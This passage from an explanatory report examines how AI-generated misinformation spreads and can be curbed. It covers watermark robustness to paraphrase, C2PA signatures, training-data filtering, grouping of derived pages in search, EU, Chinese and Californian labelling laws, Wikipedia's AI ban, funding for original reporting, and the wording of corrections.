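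Factual text offers few such choices. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia". The names, dates and figures that a fact-checker most wants to trace are therefore the parts of a text least likely to carry the mark.

### What survives copying and paraphrase

The watermark is in the words, so it survives copying and pasting. Editing weakens it quickly because each word's score also depends on the words before it. If a score depends on a word and the four before it, changing a random quarter of the words leaves about 24% of the scores intact (0.75 to the fifth power).

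OpenAI measured a similarly steep fall in its own system's detection rate. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked ones by mistake. After a quarter of the words had changed, it caught 17%. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

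Paraphrase by another model can also remove much of the signal. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), detection fell to 34.9% for one watermarked model and 57.0% for another after a single paraphrase that kept the meaning. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for three other kinds of watermark. After three rounds of paraphrasing, the detector still ranked a random marked text above a random unmarked one 80% to 87% of the time. When a model summarised the text and then expanded it again, the figure for one kind fell to 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. (These percentages are not comparable with the detection rates in the other study, which used a strict limit on false alarms.)

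Many retellings may also be too short to mark. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Europe's code of practice for marking AI output sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The library story had shrunk to about 50 words by the end of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains.

Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model chose the wording, not where the claims came from. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries Claude's mark, because Claude chooses every word. If Claude rewrote an accurate newspaper report, the result would carry the mark too. But if a person retold a chatbot's invention from memory, in their own words, the false claim would carry no mark.

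### Signed records

Under C2PA, an open standard used by camera makers and software companies, a program can attach a signed note about a file's origin. The program computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Other people can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the file afterwards, it no longer matches the code.

However, the note is easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that taking a screenshot, converting the format or just saving the file again can remove it. Copying three paragraphs from a signed document into a web page also leaves the note behind.

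Under the European code, files should carry signed, time-stamped records, and IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA meets this description. Signatories must, where feasible, preserve existing marks when their systems transform a file. More detailed information about a file's origin is optional, although it would weaken the loop most. If a record named the newspaper's report as the source of ten rewrites, a search system could treat them as one account, which it could not do from a mark showing only that AI wrote all ten.

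A signature also does not make a statement true. If Spiegel Online had signed its article about the German minister, the signature would have correctly confirmed that Spiegel Online published the extra name, even though the name was false.

### Filtering and weighting training data

Developers could remove AI-written pages before training, which would reduce the misinformation that slowly returns to models through their training data. But they would also lose a lot of accurate text. If AI wrote 24% of the pages in a collection, and a detector caught 72% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written pages, removing the flagged pages would cut the AI-written share to about 8%.

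If 10% of the AI-written pages and 5% of the human-written ones contain an error, the filter reduces the share of pages with errors from 6.2% to 5.4% and discards about nine correct pages for every wrong one. If people and AI models made errors equally often, the filter would not reduce the share at all. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between AI-written text and clearly refutable errors, and in Yu's search experiment the AI-written pages were correct more often than the originals. A filter might still help preserve variety, but it is a poor way to remove falsehoods.

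Developers could instead give derived pages less weight. If ten articles rewrite one report, each could count as a tenth of a page in training. This would keep accurate summaries without giving a mistake more weight each time it is copied. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating* describes a simulation in which a similar adjustment substantially reduced drift and error, but the researchers knew which reports were repetitions. Developers would have to identify repetitions on the web, where paraphrases are difficult to match.

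Keeping archives of text from before ChatGPT in the training data is another partial defence, because it limits the damage from repeated training. But the archives still contain their original mistakes and lack later facts.

Dated archives can also show where a claim first appeared. Regular snapshots of the marketing blogs that described a nonexistent Google update might show which blog made the claim first. Monthly snapshots would be too infrequent for a claim like Lily Ray's pizza story, which reached AI answers within a day.

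### Counting one account once

Search systems could reduce the effect of copying by grouping pages that derive from the same account. This would weaken the fast route whether people or models wrote the copies.

In the bridge example, the newspaper's report and its ten rewrites would count as one account for May, and the council's announcement as one for June. The system could then compare the two sources. The council decides when the bridge closes, so its account should carry more weight.

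The system could form the groups by looking at links, credits, publication times and shared sentences. Shared mistakes would be especially informative. Two reporters who checked with the council would both write "June" without having seen each other's work, so their agreement is weak evidence of copying. But if eleven pages misspell the chief engineer's name in the same way, they very probably have a common origin. Because even a good paraphrase tends to keep names, shared misspellings can also expose reworded copies.

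Grouping can also wrongly merge independent reports. If three reporters each phoned the council and the system treated their articles as copies, it would discard two of the three independent confirmations. A safer design would show the suspected links between pages and give partial credit for any new reporting.

This kind of grouping is still largely a proposal for AI search, and its effect on false answers has not been measured. It also doesn't help when a single page is enough to produce a false answer. An invented ranking of hot-dog eaters on a journalist's website led several AI products to give false answers, and there were no copies of it to group.

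### Labelling laws in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has two main rules for AI-written text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, a page with the law's current wording. Companies that provide AI systems must mark their output in a form that machines can detect. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and it has undergone human review or editorial control.

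Spell-checking is not enough for the exemption from labelling. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance. In principle, readers can infer from a visible label on a European news article that nobody responsible has checked it, which is more useful than knowing that a model wrote it. A missing label is harder to interpret because a person may have written the article, an editor may have reviewed it, or the publisher may have broken the law.

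Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, but that extension has expired. The Commission says that text from before August needs no label, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The marking duty excludes output that passes only between machines and that no person sees. A series of AI agents could therefore retell a report several times, and only the last one, writing for the public, would have to mark its output.

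About 190 organisations had signed the voluntary code of practice by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. Outsiders cannot yet easily check a page against every company's watermark. Anthropic offers its text detector only to selected groups, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. IPTC reports that signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a shared way of directing a query to the right detector.

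China and California have their own rules:

| Place | In force | What it requires for text |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2026, with the extension to 2 December | Machine-readable marks, and disclosure of some published text |
| China | September 2025 | Visible labels in many cases, and hidden labels in file metadata |
| California | August 2026 | No marks, because the marking duties cover images, video and audio |

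China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* also require platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels and warn users when they find one. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer a free detection tool and put hidden disclosures in pictures and recordings. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that California's new transparency rules took effect in the same week as Europe's.

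These laws could weaken both return routes if crawlers read the marks and act on them, but none of the three rules described here requires search companies or developers to make their crawlers do this. It is too early to tell whether labels have reduced the number of false claims that models repeat.

### Wikipedia's rules

People, search systems and training sets all draw on Wikipedia, so its rules can limit the spread of misinformation through all three. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that on 20 March 2026, volunteer editors of the English edition accepted a ban on using language models to write or rewrite articles. Complaints about AI-written text had been overwhelming the editors. The previous rule had only prohibited generating new articles from scratch, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

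The ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing, and they may use one to translate articles from other language editions. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the first exception's warning that a model may change a sentence's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it. Some of the AI translations that Wikipedia's editors had found earlier had the same problem.

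Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. The German edition banned AI-generated articles in February, with almost two-thirds of voters in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The English edition warns editors that some people naturally write like a language model, so style alone is weak evidence against a contributor.

A ban on AI-written articles doesn't prevent a person from writing a false sentence and citing an AI-written website. The German minister's extra name returned to Wikipedia with a press article as its source, and no rule about authorship would have stopped it. To catch the error, editors would have had to ask where the press got the name.

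### Paying for new reporting

Filtering and grouping can only sort existing reports. Someone still has to gather new information, for example by phoning the council, and rewriting the resulting article takes far less work. The formula for returning errors shows how losing fresh accounts can make an error keep growing. Suppose that 20 of every 100 accounts of a subject are fresh, 80 derive from AI output, and the multiplier is 1.2. The error settles because 0.8 × 1.2 is 0.96, which is below 1. If the number of fresh accounts falls to 10 and the other 80 remain, the AI-derived share rises to 89%. The product is then about 1.07, so the error keeps growing.

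AI companies can support reporting by paying for it, as OpenAI agreed to do with the Associated Press in 2023 and News Corp in 2024. They can also link readers to the original article. If they paid for each page a model uses, ten rewrites of a report could each earn as much as the report itself. Grouping pages that come from the same report could direct more of the money to the original reporter's employer. Licensing payments have not yet been proven to increase original reporting.

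There is better evidence that AI answers reduce visits. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. The two groups of searches were different, so the summaries may not have caused the whole gap. The Wikimedia Foundation reported later that year that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier, and blamed both AI answers and a shift towards social video.

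Contributions also fell on Stack Overflow, a large site where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about a quarter relative to similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Some of the lost questions may have been easy ones that a chatbot could answer well, but the answers stayed in private conversations, where other people could not read or correct them.

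Publishers can block AI crawlers. This may protect their income or give them bargaining power, but it also removes their reports from AI answers and leaves more room for sites that only rewrite the news.

### Corrections that don't spread the error

A publisher who corrects a claim has to decide whether to repeat it. Liu's distinction between repeating a claim and rejecting it is useful here. The newspaper could publish any of these sentences about the bridge:

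| Sentence | Repeats "May" | Rejects "May" |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge will close in June. | No | No |
| The bridge will close in June, not in May as we first reported. | Yes | Yes |
| Reports differ on whether the bridge will close in May or June. | Yes | No |

The first sentence gives later writers nothing false to copy, so it suits an error that few people have seen. But someone who has already read "May" elsewhere might not realise it is a correction. The second is better once the error has spread, because it connects the false version to the true one. The third keeps the error in circulation after the newspaper knows the answer, even though it may look fair.

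Where a source rejects a false claim probably matters too. When Daniel Griffin posted false chatbot answers as examples of error, other AI systems repeated the answers without the warning. A model should be less likely to drop a rejection placed in the same sentence as the false detail than a note at the top of the page. This is a reasonable inference from how retelling removes hedges, but the experiments on retelling did not test corrections.

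The newspaper should also correct the original article at its existing address, so that search systems replace the old version when they next fetch it. Publishing only a separate correction would leave the uncorrected article available. Copies on other sites need their own corrections. In Liu's experiment, removing a false detail from earlier AI-written articles had little effect while the outside sources still contained it. A record of which pages derived from the report would show the newspaper which sites to contact. Errors that reach models through training data take longer to correct, since an archive may keep the uncorrected version and a later training set may include both versions.

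AI systems seem to pick up some corrections. They rejected false narratives more often when fact-checkers had addressed them, but still gave misinformation on some subjects after Full Fact had written about them. Neither result isolates the effect of a correction. To measure it, fact-checkers could publish corrections for a random half of a hundred obscure false claims and ask chatbots the same questions about all of them before and after. They would need to ask with search on and off, and again when the next models came out, to see whether a correction had reached the models through search, through training or not at all.
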